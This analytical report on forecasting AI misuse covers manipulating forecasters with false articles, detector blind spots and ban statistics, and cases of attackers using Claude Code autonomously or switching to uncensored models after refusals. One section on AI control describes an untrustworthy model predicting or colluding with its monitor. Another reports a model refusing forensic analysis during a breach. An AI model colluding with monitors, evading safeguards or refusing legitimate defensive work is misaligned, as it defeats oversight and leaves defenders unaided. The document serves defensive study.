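Outsiders usually can't change a forecaster's instructions without breaking into the system or bribing someone who works on it. This makes instructions harder to manipulate than news, but a change could shift every forecast in the same direction. Lu and Zhang give a rough idea of how large the shift could be. They instructed one of their models to pay more attention to base rates and made it filter articles more strictly, and its average forecast fell from 49% to 39%. Because they made both changes together, the effect of the instructions alone is unknown.

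That change was honest and made the forecasts more accurate. A hostile change could be worded just as reasonably as the line in SaferAI's prompt that told its simulated experts to allow for "real-world friction". The insurer can compare the instructions with an approved copy, but there is no approved copy of future news. Web pages can also contain text that a model mistakes for instructions. Zhang and Stadie's articles contained no such text, so false facts alone were enough to distort the forecasts.

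### One influence, many forecasters

False information can distort many forecasts at once when forecasters share data or models. If a false incident enters the OECD's counts, it affects every forecaster who uses those counts, including a person who draws a trend line by hand. If many companies use the same language model, a false article that distorts the model's forecasts at one company will probably distort them at the others.

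Input that misleads one model often misleads others too. *GENADA* (2026) explains that models trained for the same task can respond similarly to small changes in their input. Lu and Zhang found that articles written by one model also misled a forecaster built on a different company's model. In Zhang and Stadie's tests on prediction-market questions, models from different companies all reversed between 73% and 77% of opposing forecasts. The range was wider for share prices, from 75% to 97%. Not every model is misled, though, as Claude's response to the hot-dog page shows.

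Asking several models and taking the median forecast may not help, even if the models respond independently. Suppose three models all disagree with a false article at first, and each has a 74% chance of reversing its forecast after reading it. The chance that at least two reverse, which also reverses the median, is 83%, so the median is more likely to reverse than a single forecast is. The median protects the insurer only if most of the models never see the article or usually keep their forecasts after reading it.

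### When misusers respond to an honest forecast

A forecast can also go wrong because people believe it. If an insurer publishes a forecast that hospitals are at high risk, hospitals may improve their defences and gangs may attack schools instead. The forecast has then changed what it was meant to predict, without anyone tampering with it. Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction in 2020, but the worry is older. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts how the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself by changing how people behave. Traffic forecasts can also invalidate themselves, when drivers avoid a road because they expect a jam. Other forecasts can fulfil themselves, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes. A report that a new fraud is likely to spread may give criminals the idea.

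A simple example shows how such a response can make forecasts unstable. Suppose that misuse would reach 100 attacks a year if everyone expected none, and that each forecast attack reduces the actual number by $b$ because people prepare. The forecaster always repeats last year's number:

$$m_t = \max(0,\ 100 - b f_t), \qquad f_{t+1} = m_t$$

Here $f_t$ is the forecast for year $t$ and $m_t$ is the number of attacks. With a first forecast of 50, the results are:

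| Year | Forecast, b = 0.5 | Attacks, b = 0.5 | Forecast, b = 1.5 | Attacks, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 75 | 63 | 25 | 63 |
| 3 | 63 | 69 | 63 | 6 |
| 4 | 69 | 66 | 6 | 91 |
| 5 | 66 | 67 | 91 | 0 |
| 6 | 67 | 66 | 0 | 100 |
| 7 | 66 | 67 | 100 | 0 |

With the weaker response, the forecast settles near 67. With the stronger one, it eventually swings between 0 and 100 and is as wrong as possible every year. In a quiet year people take fewer precautions, and attacks return.

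The forecast equals the outcome at $100/(1+b)$, which is 67 when $b$ is 0.5 and 40 when it is 1.5. The gap from that level is multiplied by $-b$ each year, so it shrinks if $b$ is below 1, and if $b$ is above 1 it grows until the number of attacks reaches zero. A forecaster who knew that $b$ was 1.5 could publish 40 and be right. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves the much more general result that accurate forecasts are always possible, however they influence events, but are often undesirable. When $b$ is 1.5, a forecast of 40 is accurate but leaves 40 attacks, whereas a forecast of 67 is wrong by 67 because it prevents them all. But an insurer who exaggerated on purpose would soon lose people's trust, and $b$ would fall.

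### How a good defence makes a forecast look wrong

Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 60% chance that ransomware will close a large hospital network next year, and 60% is correct if nobody acts. The hospitals act on the warning and reduce the chance to 10%, and no attack succeeds. The forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.36, while a forecaster who had said 10% without warning anyone would score 0.01. Ranking the two by score would favor the less useful forecaster.

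The problem continues if developers train the next model on the result. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how people who act on a forecast to prevent an outcome also change the data for later models. The new model may learn that warnings like this one were false alarms. A forecaster could avoid some of the confusion by giving two probabilities, such as 60% if the hospitals do nothing and 10% if they act, though only the second could be scored if the hospitals act. To measure the effect of the warning, the insurer could send it to a random half of its hospital customers first and compare the two groups, but it would have to justify leaving the other half uninformed.

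### Has anyone tried it?

There is very little evidence of real attempts to manipulate forecasts of AI misuse. The false articles and hot-dog claims were experiments, and the traders on Polymarket wanted to win bets on cryptocurrency. In August 2026, a fake poll raised fears about election betting, but *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (Allyn, 2026) reports that it may not have been an attempt to rig the markets.

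The closest precedent is the concern that terrorists would place bets on the Policy Analysis Market to draw attention away from their real targets. In 2003, partly amid this concern, the US government cancelled the market, which was planned for predictions about political events in the Middle East. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that it would not have accepted bets on where or when an attack would happen.

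The lack of known cases of manipulation is weak evidence of safety, because successful manipulation would look like an ordinary forecasting error. But perhaps few people have tried. A gang earns money from ransoms, and so far few misuse forecasts have been important enough to be worth distorting. This could change if insurers used these forecasts to set prices.

### Secrecy or public scoring

Keeping forecasts secret makes it harder for misusers to respond to them, but it does little against false news. Zhang and Stadie assumed an attacker who knew the question but not the forecast or the model. Anyone can guess that insurers ask about ransomware losses, and if the insurer uses a public chatbot, a gang can also ask it the same question. Secrecy helps more when the forecast relies on private information, such as which customers have weak backups.

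Public scoring lets outsiders check whether a forecaster is any good instead of relying on its owner's word. But false articles can distort some forecasts without changing average accuracy, and a useful warning can score badly. Outsiders therefore also need to see the individual forecasts, the sources behind them, and what people did in response.

The insurer should decide how much of a forecast to publish based on how much it would help a gang. A forecast of total ransomware losses gives a gang little help in choosing a victim, so the insurer can publish it immediately. A ranking of hospitals by risk would show gangs which ones to target. The insurer could give that ranking to an independent body before the year begins, and the body could later publish how accurate the ranking was without naming the hospitals. This would keep the ranking from gangs and stop the insurer from quietly dropping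 its bad forecasts. The case for keeping everything secret is weak, because there is little evidence of manipulation and much more of ordinary forecasting error.

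## What do AI systems that detect misuse catch and miss?

Forecasters use past cases of detected misuse to make their predictions, and later cases to score them. A kind of attack that no detector finds will be missing from both sets of cases.

A company that hosts a model can see what its users ask for, but seldom what they do with the answers. The victim of a ransomware attack seldom learns which tools the gang used, even though the damage is visible. The gang's own computers may hold records of both its requests to the model and the attack, but investigators rarely get to read them.

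### From automated flag to ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles users who may be planning violence. Automated systems scan conversations and behaviour using classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models and blocklists. Trained staff read each flagged conversation in context and decide whether to dismiss it, pass it on for closer review or ban the user. Banned users can appeal. If staff see an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI tells the police.

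Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says its classifiers are Claude models, some with extra training and some with only a prompt, and that each checks for a particular kind of violation. For agents that operate a computer, Anthropic also has a model summarise the activity, and people review the users whose summaries look harmful. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* adds that investigators follow leads from partners and public sources, and use their findings to improve the classifiers.

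Claude classifiers that monitor Claude's users may share blind spots with the Claude model that answers those users. If Claude answers a harmful request because it looks innocent, a classifier may fail to flag it for the same reason. Extra training should reduce this problem, and so should summaries, which can reveal a pattern across many harmless-looking conversations. Anthropic could measure how much these measures help by taking the harmful requests that Claude answered and counting how many the classifiers flagged.

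The total number of bans is a poor measure of misuse. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million reported for the previous six months. These totals include people who broke the terms of service or lived in unsupported regions, and Anthropic doesn't explain the increase. An insurer who extended this trend would forecast about 90 million bans for the second half of 2026.

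Appeals give a rough idea of how many bans are mistakes. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. If 11% of all bans were wrong, 1.2 million accounts were banned by mistake. The real number is probably lower, because innocent users have more reason to appeal. But it is probably above 42,000, because many people don't bother to appeal.

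### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a company has a million accounts and 100 of them belong to misusers. Its detector catches 95% of the misusers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 95 misusers and about 1,000 innocent users, so only one flag in twelve is right. In general,

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{b\,c}{b\,c+(1-b)\,f}$$

where $b$ is the base rate of misusers, $c$ is the share of them that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of innocent users it flags. When $b$ is tiny, even a very small $f$ produces most of the flags.

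Human review helps, but it has to be very accurate. If reviewers judge 95% of the flagged accounts correctly, they will ban 90 misusers and 50 innocent users, so more than a third of the bans will be wrong.

False alarms also make flag counts nearly useless for measuring trends. If the number of misusers doubles to 200, flags rise by only 9%, from 1,095 to 1,190. If misuse stays the same but the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, flags nearly double.

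Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to build a classifier that finds conversations about developing nuclear weapons. In a test on hundreds of artificial prompts, it caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. But when Anthropic used it on real conversations, it wrongly flagged some that were only about events in the Middle East, which had put nuclear weapons in the news. Anthropic found that these were harmless by having a model summarise flagged conversations in groups.

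The test was too small to rule out a serious false-alarm problem. The classifier labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly, which implies that just over a quarter of them were harmless. Even a set of 1,000 prompts would have included only about 270 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations would flag none of those 270 about three times in four, but it would still raise 1,000 false alarms in every million harmless conversations.

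### 832 accounts that Anthropic banned

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the most detailed provider study of AI-assisted hacking. It examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers selected those with enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques, then matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that SaferAI uses in its risk models.

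About two-thirds of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts.

Anthropic's score adds up points for the threat the attacker poses, the help the model gave and the actual or possible harm. SaferAI multiplies its factors, so an attack with no chance of success has an expected loss of zero. Anthropic's score can be high even if there is no known victim, because it is meant to show which accounts deserve attention. Guru and colleagues warn that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed, so an insurer can't use it to estimate losses.

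The share of banned accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping people carry out more sophisticated attacks, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Better detection could explain the whole rise. Suppose there are 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk misusers in each half, and Anthropic catches and bans 40% of the low-risk ones in both halves. If it catches and bans 20% of the higher-risk ones in the first half and 51% in the second, their share of the bans rises from 33% to 56%, even though misuse has not changed.

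The techniques changed much less than the risk categories. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves. Searches for user accounts on a victim's system became 8.9% more common, and phishing became 8.6% less common. A modest change in scores can move many accounts across a threshold. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of six points would raise the share of accounts above the threshold from 33% to 56%.

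MITRE ATT&CK also has no entry for an AI that chains the steps of an attack together without a person directing each one. This feature distinguished the most dangerous account, which belonged to a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, a programming agent, to run much of an espionage campaign autonomously, and received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts, so a forecaster who saw only the technique counts would not have noticed what set it apart.

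### Logs from attackers' machines

Cisco's threat research group, Talos, studied files that AI tools had left on attackers' machines. Programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini save logs of their users' prompts. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Talos found the files because attackers had accidentally exposed them online. The sample therefore overrepresents careless attackers, who may use AI differently from careful ones.

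These files sometimes show what an attack achieved. One French-speaking attacker used AI to build a system for stealing login details, scanned 9,180 internet-connected machines and took data from 54 of them. An AI provider might have seen the attacker's requests for the code, but probably not the 54 break-ins. In another case, the files contain messages for a mass-mailing campaign but no confirmation that anyone sent them.

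Cisco Talos found that skill largely determined what attackers could accomplish with AI, and that novices built tools but struggled to improve them. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic found only a weak correlation, 0.28, between an attacker's technical skill and the rest of the risk score. These findings can both be true, because Anthropic mainly scores what people ask for, while Talos could often see how well the result worked. An insurer should give more weight to Talos' finding here, since losses depend on whether attacks work.

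Even with a detailed log, it may be unclear whether something is misuse. One Portuguese-speaking operator used 64 AI sessions to test the security of Brazilian websites. A report attributed to a security company suggests that some of the work was legitimate, but the operator also tried passwords on infrastructure that did not belong to the target. Two insurers who count cases from such logs could reasonably disagree about how to count this one.

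### Language models as incident analysts

Investigators can also use language models to examine attacks from the victim's side. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 25 security incidents, adapted mostly from training exercises for junior analysts. The models had to answer 229 questions about the incidents and could run tools to inspect network recordings, copies of a computer's memory and suspicious files.

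The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 82% of an incident's questions correctly on average but got every answer right in only eight of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 81% and fully solved five. Each incident had about nine questions, so if Claude's errors were independent, it would have fully solved only about four incidents. Its mistakes therefore seem to cluster in certain incidents. One reason is that some questions depend on earlier answers. For example, a model that fails to extract a malicious file from a network recording can't answer later questions about the file.

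The models did better at deciding whether a security alert was real. GPT-5 correctly judged 98 of 100 alerts in one set and 34 of 35 in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 54 of the 55 real attacks across both sets but also judged seven of the 80 false alerts to be real. Real attacks accounted for half the alerts in the first set and one-seventh in the second, but they can be far rarer in practice. If a company received 10,000 alerts of which ten were real, a model with Claude Sonnet 4.5's error rates would pass on about ten real alerts and 870 false ones.

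GPT-5 accepted none of the 80 false alerts, which is a good result, but 80 alerts are too few to rule out a 1% error rate. A model that wrongly accepts 1% of false alerts would accept none of 80 about 45% of the time, and it would accept about 100 out of 10,000. Each of the four models in the alert test found four of the five real attacks in the second set. If they all missed the same attack, asking several models would not have helped to find it.

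These results are for models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones probably do better. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were already far ahead of the older models in the test. But the questions were about what the attackers did, not whether they used AI, so a future model could reconstruct every step of a ransomware attack and still not be able to tell the insurer whether to classify it as AI-assisted.

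Safeguards against misuse can also prevent detection. During a breach in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company's main cloud language model refused to analyse forensic data, according to Cisco Talos. Campbell and colleagues had found similar refusals when students used language models to defend networks in a competition.

### What each record leaves out

Misuse of downloaded models is the largest gap in providers' records. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers have no account to ban, and no company reads their prompts. Talos saw one attacker switch from a model that refused a task to an uncensored one that completed it, so the first model's provider could have recorded only the refusal.

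A shift towards downloaded models could make misuse appear to fall while it was rising. Suppose there are 1,000 misusers, 20% of them use downloaded models, and providers catch half of the rest, or 400. A year later there are 1,200 misusers, and half use downloaded models. If providers still catch half of the rest, they catch only 300. Recorded misuse has fallen by 25%, although actual misuse has risen by 20%.

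| Record | What it shows best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bans | What people asked Claude to do | Other companies' models, downloaded models, users whom nobody flagged and most of the resulting harm |
| Talos' logs | How attackers worked with AI, and sometimes the result | Attackers who protected their files, and probably much use of downloaded models |
| Evidence from a victim's network | The steps of the attack and the damage | Attacks that nobody noticed, and usually whether the attacker used AI |

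Provider records can also exaggerate the role of AI. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre in Latin America that Russian operatives ran with help from ChatGPT. Much of what the centre published seems to have been original work by local employees, who did not know whom they were working for. A database that lists the whole operation as AI misuse would attribute their work to AI.

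Counting banned accounts can also overstate the number of attackers. Axios reports that some of the attackers in Talos' study seemed to be using compromised company AI accounts. One attacker might go through several of these, and each ban would add an innocent company's account to the count.

Published case studies are even less representative. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, which "aren't typical misuse". An LLM analyst that learns about AI crime from such reports may overestimate how often criminals do something new. Only one case, in which someone illicitly copied a model's abilities, involved the Claude Fable or Mythos-class models. These more capable models may have better protection or fewer users, or their misuse may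 be harder to find.

### Looking where misuse is expected

Police forces have had a related problem with software that predicts where crime will occur. In 2016, Lum and Isaac ran a predictive-policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. It would have sent officers mainly to neighbourhoods that already had many recorded drug crimes, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. Officers find more crime where they patrol, so their records then seem to confirm the prediction.

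The same thing can happen to a provider's records. Suppose there are 200 cases of hacking and 200 of fraud every quarter, and each of ten investigators can find 5% of the cases of whichever kind they work on. The first quarter's records happen to show 60 hacking cases and 40 fraud cases. If the provider then assigns six investigators to hacking and four to fraud, they will find 60 and 40 again. The records will stay the same every quarter, which will look like evidence that hacking is more common.

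If the provider concentrates more strongly on whatever it found most, the error grows. The last column of the table shows what happens when the provider assigns investigators' time in proportion to the square of the previous quarter's counts.

| Quarter | Hacking and fraud found, time in proportion to past counts | Hacking and fraud found, time in proportion to squared counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
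| 2 | 60 and 40 | 69 and 31 |
| 3 | 60 and 40 | 84 and 16 |
| 4 | 60 and 40 | 96 and 4 |

A forecaster who saw only the last column would predict that fraud was about to disappear. In 2018, Ensign and colleagues proved that a similar feedback loop can send nearly all patrols to one area even if its crime rate is only slightly higher than another's. They found that including crimes reported by residents weakens the loop but does not remove it. To correct for it, they gave less weight to crimes found in heavily patrolled areas. In the example, dividing each count by the number of investigators gives ten cases per investigator for both hacking and fraud, which correctly shows that they are equally common.

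AI providers could create such a loop. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has expanded its classifiers to detect techniques associated with high risk scores. This makes sense for safety, but next year's bans will probably include more accounts that use those techniques, even if attackers don't use them more often. Guru and colleagues also expect the techniques to become common, so better detection could make their forecast look right. The comparison with policing isn't exact, because a classifier can scan many conversations at once and a patrol can't be everywhere. But human reviewers are scarce, and a classifier can only look for the kinds of misuse that someone has trained or instructed it to find.

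### Estimating what nobody caught

Two detectors can help estimate how much misuse both of them missed. Ecologists use the same idea to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch another batch and see what share have marks. If one detector finds $n_1$ cases, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ cases appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 cases and each detector finds 500. If the detectors work independently, the second will find half of the cases that the first found, so 250 will appear on both lists. The estimate is then 500 × 500 / 250 = 1,000, which is correct.

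| Cases on both lists | Estimated total | Missed by both, estimated | Missed by both, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1,667 | 817 | 150 |
| 250 | 1,000 | 250 | 250 |
| 400 | 625 | 25 | 400 |

The estimate is too low if both detectors find the same obvious cases and overlook the same subtle ones. They might then have 400 cases in common, which would reduce the estimate to 625 and make it seem that the detectors together missed only 25 cases when they actually missed 400. The estimate is too high if the detectors specialise in different kinds of misuse, or if a criminal uses different names and nobody notices that two entries describe the same person.

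The estimate is especially poor when both detectors miss most cases. If each catches a share $p$ of the cases and their misses have correlation $r$, the estimate is the true total multiplied by

$$\frac{p}{p+r(1-p)}$$

Kohli found an error correlation of 0.39 among nine models on a different task. If misuse detectors had the same correlation and each caught half of 1,000 cases, the estimated total would be about 720. If each caught only a tenth, it would be about 220. An insurer would need the estimate most when detectors miss most cases.

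A second detector built on another company's model may miss many of the same cases as the first. A source that finds cases in a different way, such as Talos' logs, is better to compare with a provider's list of bans. Even these two may not be independent, because attackers who leave their files exposed are probably also easier for the provider to catch. That would make the overlap too large and the estimate of total misuse too low. If both lists exclude downloaded models, they can't be used to estimate how much misuse happens on those models.

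### Can one model be relied on to watch another?

Researchers in AI control, who study how to limit harm from models that may be untrustworthy, generally advise against relying on one model alone to monitor another, especially if the two are closely related. They favour adding other checks, including human review, and testing the whole system against deliberate attempts to defeat it.

Results from studies of untrustworthy models apply only partly to human misusers. A developer can run a model through the same test thousands of times, which nobody can do with a ransomware gang. The developer can also record nearly everything the model does on the developer's own systems, whereas a gang does much of its work elsewhere and can switch to another company's model or a downloaded one. People are easier to monitor in one respect. An untrustworthy model might share enough training with the model monitoring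 it to predict its judgements, or even cooperate with it, while a criminal has no such connection to a provider's classifier.

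## Which arrangements make forecasts less dependent on the AI being watched?

The best ways to make a misuse forecast more independent are to use evidence that no AI system produced and to have people make their own forecasts before they see the AI's. Both are expensive. Using a model from another company is much cheaper but usually helps less, because models share many errors. A statistical baseline and regular scoring help show when an AI forecaster is going wrong, but they can't replace an independent opinion.

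| Arrangement | What it can fix | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| People working with AI forecasters | Errors that people and models don't share | Experts' time | Gains in most studies, losses in some |
| A statistical baseline beside every AI forecast | Forecasts that stray from past frequencies for no good reason | Very little, once someone has counted the cases | Good for economic data, thin for misuse |
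| Forecasters with different training or developers | Errors peculiar to one model | A dollar or two per question | Modest gains |
| Regular scoring on resolved questions | Errors that recur, such as forecasts too close to 50% | Months of waiting, and the work of writing clear questions | Good for ordinary questions, but few misuse questions have resolved |
| Evidence from outside the AI system | Cases that AI-made records miss or mislabel | Surveys, investigations and agreements to share data | Better for total harm than for AI's part in it |

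### How much weight a second forecaster deserves

Suppose the insurer has two forecasts of next year's ransomware losses, and neither forecaster is too high or too low on average. Their errors have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $r$. If the insurer gives the first forecast a weight of $w$ and the other $1-w$, the variance of the combined error is

$$V = w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\,r\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

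The weight that makes this as small as possible, and the variance that results, are

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - r\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}, \qquad V^* = \frac{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2(1-r^2)}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

The table's baseline is an AI forecaster whose errors have a variance of 1. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured them for forecasts of AI misuse.

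| Added forecaster | Standard deviation | Correlation with the AI | Weight on the original AI | Combined variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 100% | 1.00 |
| An equally good AI | 1.0 | 0.8 | 50% | 0.90 |
| A human panel | 1.3 | 0.2 | 66% | 0.75 |
| The same panel, influenced by the AI | 1.3 | 0.5 | 75% | 0.91 |

The human panel is less accurate than either AI, but it helps more than the second AI because it mostly makes different errors. If the panel sees the AI's forecast first and drifts towards it, nearly all of that advantage can disappear. The last row assumes that seeing the forecast doesn't make the panel more accurate. Using both AIs and the independent panel would lower the variance to 0.70.

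An insurer who doesn't know the right weights can take a simple average. With the independent panel, that gives a variance of 0.80, still better than adding the second AI. But if the panel's standard deviation were above 1.54, the average would be worse than the AI's forecast alone.

Real gains tend to be smaller, because forecasters of the same event share the error that comes from what nobody could predict. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) combined an AI system's forecasts with market prices on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. The AI had a Brier score of 0.126, the market 0.111 and the combination 0.106, with about a third of the weight on the AI. These figures imply an error correlation of about 0.8. Adding the AI improved on the market's score by 4.5%, compared with 25% in the example. On an easier set of questions, the AI scored 0.075, the market 0.097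 and the combination 0.079, slightly worse than the AI alone.

### People and AI together

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) reports a larger test on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a human crowd or a statistical method. The test combined these with forecasts from four open language models that had no access to news. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than the existing forecasts, but the combined forecasts scored 3.35% better than the existing ones (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The gain was about as large on 1,173 later questions, but that gain could be due to chance.

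The models helped most where few people had made forecasts. They received about 20% of the weight in the quarter of markets and crowds with the fewest participants, and 3% in the quarter with the most. Questions about AI misuse rarely attract many forecasters, so the models may help more with them than with most questions, though Tiwari and colleagues did not test them separately.

The possible gain from combining the models' forecasts with the existing one fell by about half when the models saw the existing forecast before giving their own.

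People who consult an AI may lose some independence but gain accuracy. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people six questions and found that access to an AI assistant made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. Even an assistant that the researchers had designed to be overconfident helped. But the benefit may differ widely between people. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, a pilot study with questions from Polymarket, Ming (2026) found that most people either deferred to the model or used it to confirm a guess they had already made. Those who deferred did as well as the model, and those who confirmed their guess did worse. A minority reasoned with the model and matched or beat the market.

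The insurer could avoid both problems by having people write down their forecasts first, then combining them with the AI's by a fixed rule. People could discuss the AI's reasoning afterwards and record a revised forecast. If the insurer keeps both versions, it can later check whether the discussion helped.

Adding human judgment to a model's forecasts doesn't always improve them. In a tournament to predict the success of new ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that combining the best human evaluator with the best model did worse than using the model alone. The paper used standard rules for combining forecasts and doesn't rule out gains from people and models working together. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large field experiment on retail demand in which automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the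 forecast period was short. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports an experiment by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of people and models did better than groups of either alone.

None of these studies tested forecasts of AI misuse. They support asking people as well as models, but the insurer can't use them to estimate how much that would help.

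### A simple baseline

A baseline takes the least work of the five arrangements. If reported ransomware losses had doubled in two of the past ten years, the insurer could compare the AI's 30% forecast with a base rate of about 20%. A common adjustment adds 0.5 to the number of years when losses doubled and 0.5 to the number when they didn't, which gives (2 + 0.5)/(10 + 1), or 23%. If losses had never doubled, the same adjustment would give 4.5% instead of a misleading zero.

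The AI may have good reasons to differ from the baseline, such as the arrest of a gang's leaders. The baseline makes the analyst look for those reasons. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports a survey of people who build forecasting bots, in which 40% of the 15 most successful said they calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower-scoring half. This is only a correlation, and careful builders probably do other things well too.

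A baseline can also form part of the forecast. Tiwari and colleagues tested a set of standard statistical methods, alone and combined with language models, on 520 questions about subjects such as economic statistics and armed conflict. Adding the language models lowered the Brier score from 0.174 to 0.169.

A baseline can be calculated without a language model, but the incident counts it uses may depend on one. OpenAI's models label the incidents in the OECD's counts, so a baseline that uses those counts repeats any mistakes in the labels. It also can't account for a kind of attack that has never happened.

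### Different models, or different information

Several weaker models can sometimes replace a stronger one. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, compared 70 AI forecasters in 16 groups. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest. Each group had about 70 pairs, so someone who had to choose a pair in advance should expect a smaller benefit. Adding more models did not reliably improve the result.

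One small test suggests that an insurer should look for a model with different training before looking for one from a different developer. Aitchison and colleagues found that mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two, on a 100-point scale. Adding a model with extra training on forecasting questions gained about 2.7 points, even though that model, like GPT-5, came from OpenAI.

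The information a model is given can matter even more. When Alur and colleagues switched off their system's search tool, its Brier score on 64 live markets rose from 0.10 to 0.36, worse than answering 50% every time. Two models that use the same news are therefore less independent than they seem. The insurer might gain more by giving one model only its private claims data and the other only public news. This would also limit the damage from a false article, because the model with the claims data wouldn't see it.

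Discussion between models seems to help only if the models differ. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that discussion improved accuracy in mixed groups but not in groups made up of copies of one model.

Money is rarely the obstacle. The 15 most successful bot builders in the Metaculus survey spent about $1.40 per question.

### What regular scoring can correct

Scoring is useful because it allows the insurer to correct errors that recur. Alur and colleagues found that language models' forecasts were often too close to 50%. For example, a model might give 60% to an event whose true chance was 85%. A standard correction, called Platt scaling, turns each forecast $p$ into a new forecast $q$:

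$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The values of $a$ and $b$ come from past forecasts and their outcomes. If $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 2, the correction squares the odds, so 70% becomes 84% and 30% becomes 16%. In an analysis by Metaculus, Platt scaling improved the bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016.

The same correction could be dangerous for rare kinds of misuse. With these values, it turns a 5% forecast into 0.3%. If the insurer derived the correction from ordinary questions and applied it to an attack that could close every hospital in a city, it might dismiss a well-founded warning. The insurer should correct such forecasts only if it has enough outcomes from similar events.

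Getting enough outcomes takes planning. Tiwari and colleagues' system waited for 150 resolved questions before it used any learned weights. At ten misuse questions a year, an insurer would wait 15 years, and the forecaster would be obsolete by then. With thirteen questions a month, the insurer would have enough within a year. It could ask about reported attacks on particular industries or regions, for example. These outcomes would not be fully independent, because one large gang can affect many industries at once. The insurer would therefore learn less from 150 of them than from 150 unrelated events.

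Testing on past events is faster, but a model may already have information about the outcomes, and instructing it to ignore that information doesn't solve the problem. Metaculus cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores between models told to ignore the information and models that didn't have it. Forecasts made before the outcome are therefore much better evidence.

The insurer should also keep the people who score a forecaster separate from those who sell it. Jackson and colleagues report a similar view from their workshop, that no organisation should audit an AI developer to which it has provided services.

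### Insurance claims, police reports and surveys

Outside evidence addresses the circularity most directly, because it can reveal harm that the AI provider's systems never recorded. The three main sources miss different cases. Insurance claims come with documented losses but cover only insured victims, and usually only losses above the deductible. Police reports also cover uninsured victims, but many victims never report the crime. A survey of randomly chosen businesses can reach victims who told neither an insurer nor the police.

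A survey has to be large to detect change. Suppose ransomware hits 2% of businesses a year. A random survey of 2,000 businesses would find about 40 victims, and the 95% range for the true rate would run from about 1.4% to 2.6%. A doubling to 4% the next year would be clear, but a rise to 2.4% would be hard to tell from chance. Most polls by security firms can't provide such an estimate, because they sample people who work in security or have already suffered an attack.

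These sources measure total ransomware much better than AI-assisted ransomware. Jackson and colleagues note that the usual databases of software flaws do not record whether AI played a part, and that estimates of damage vary widely between sources. They also warn that as AI spreads into ordinary software, attacks made without AI will become hard to find, leaving investigators with nothing to compare AI-assisted attacks with. Only experiments that give some participants access to AI may then be able to measure uplift.

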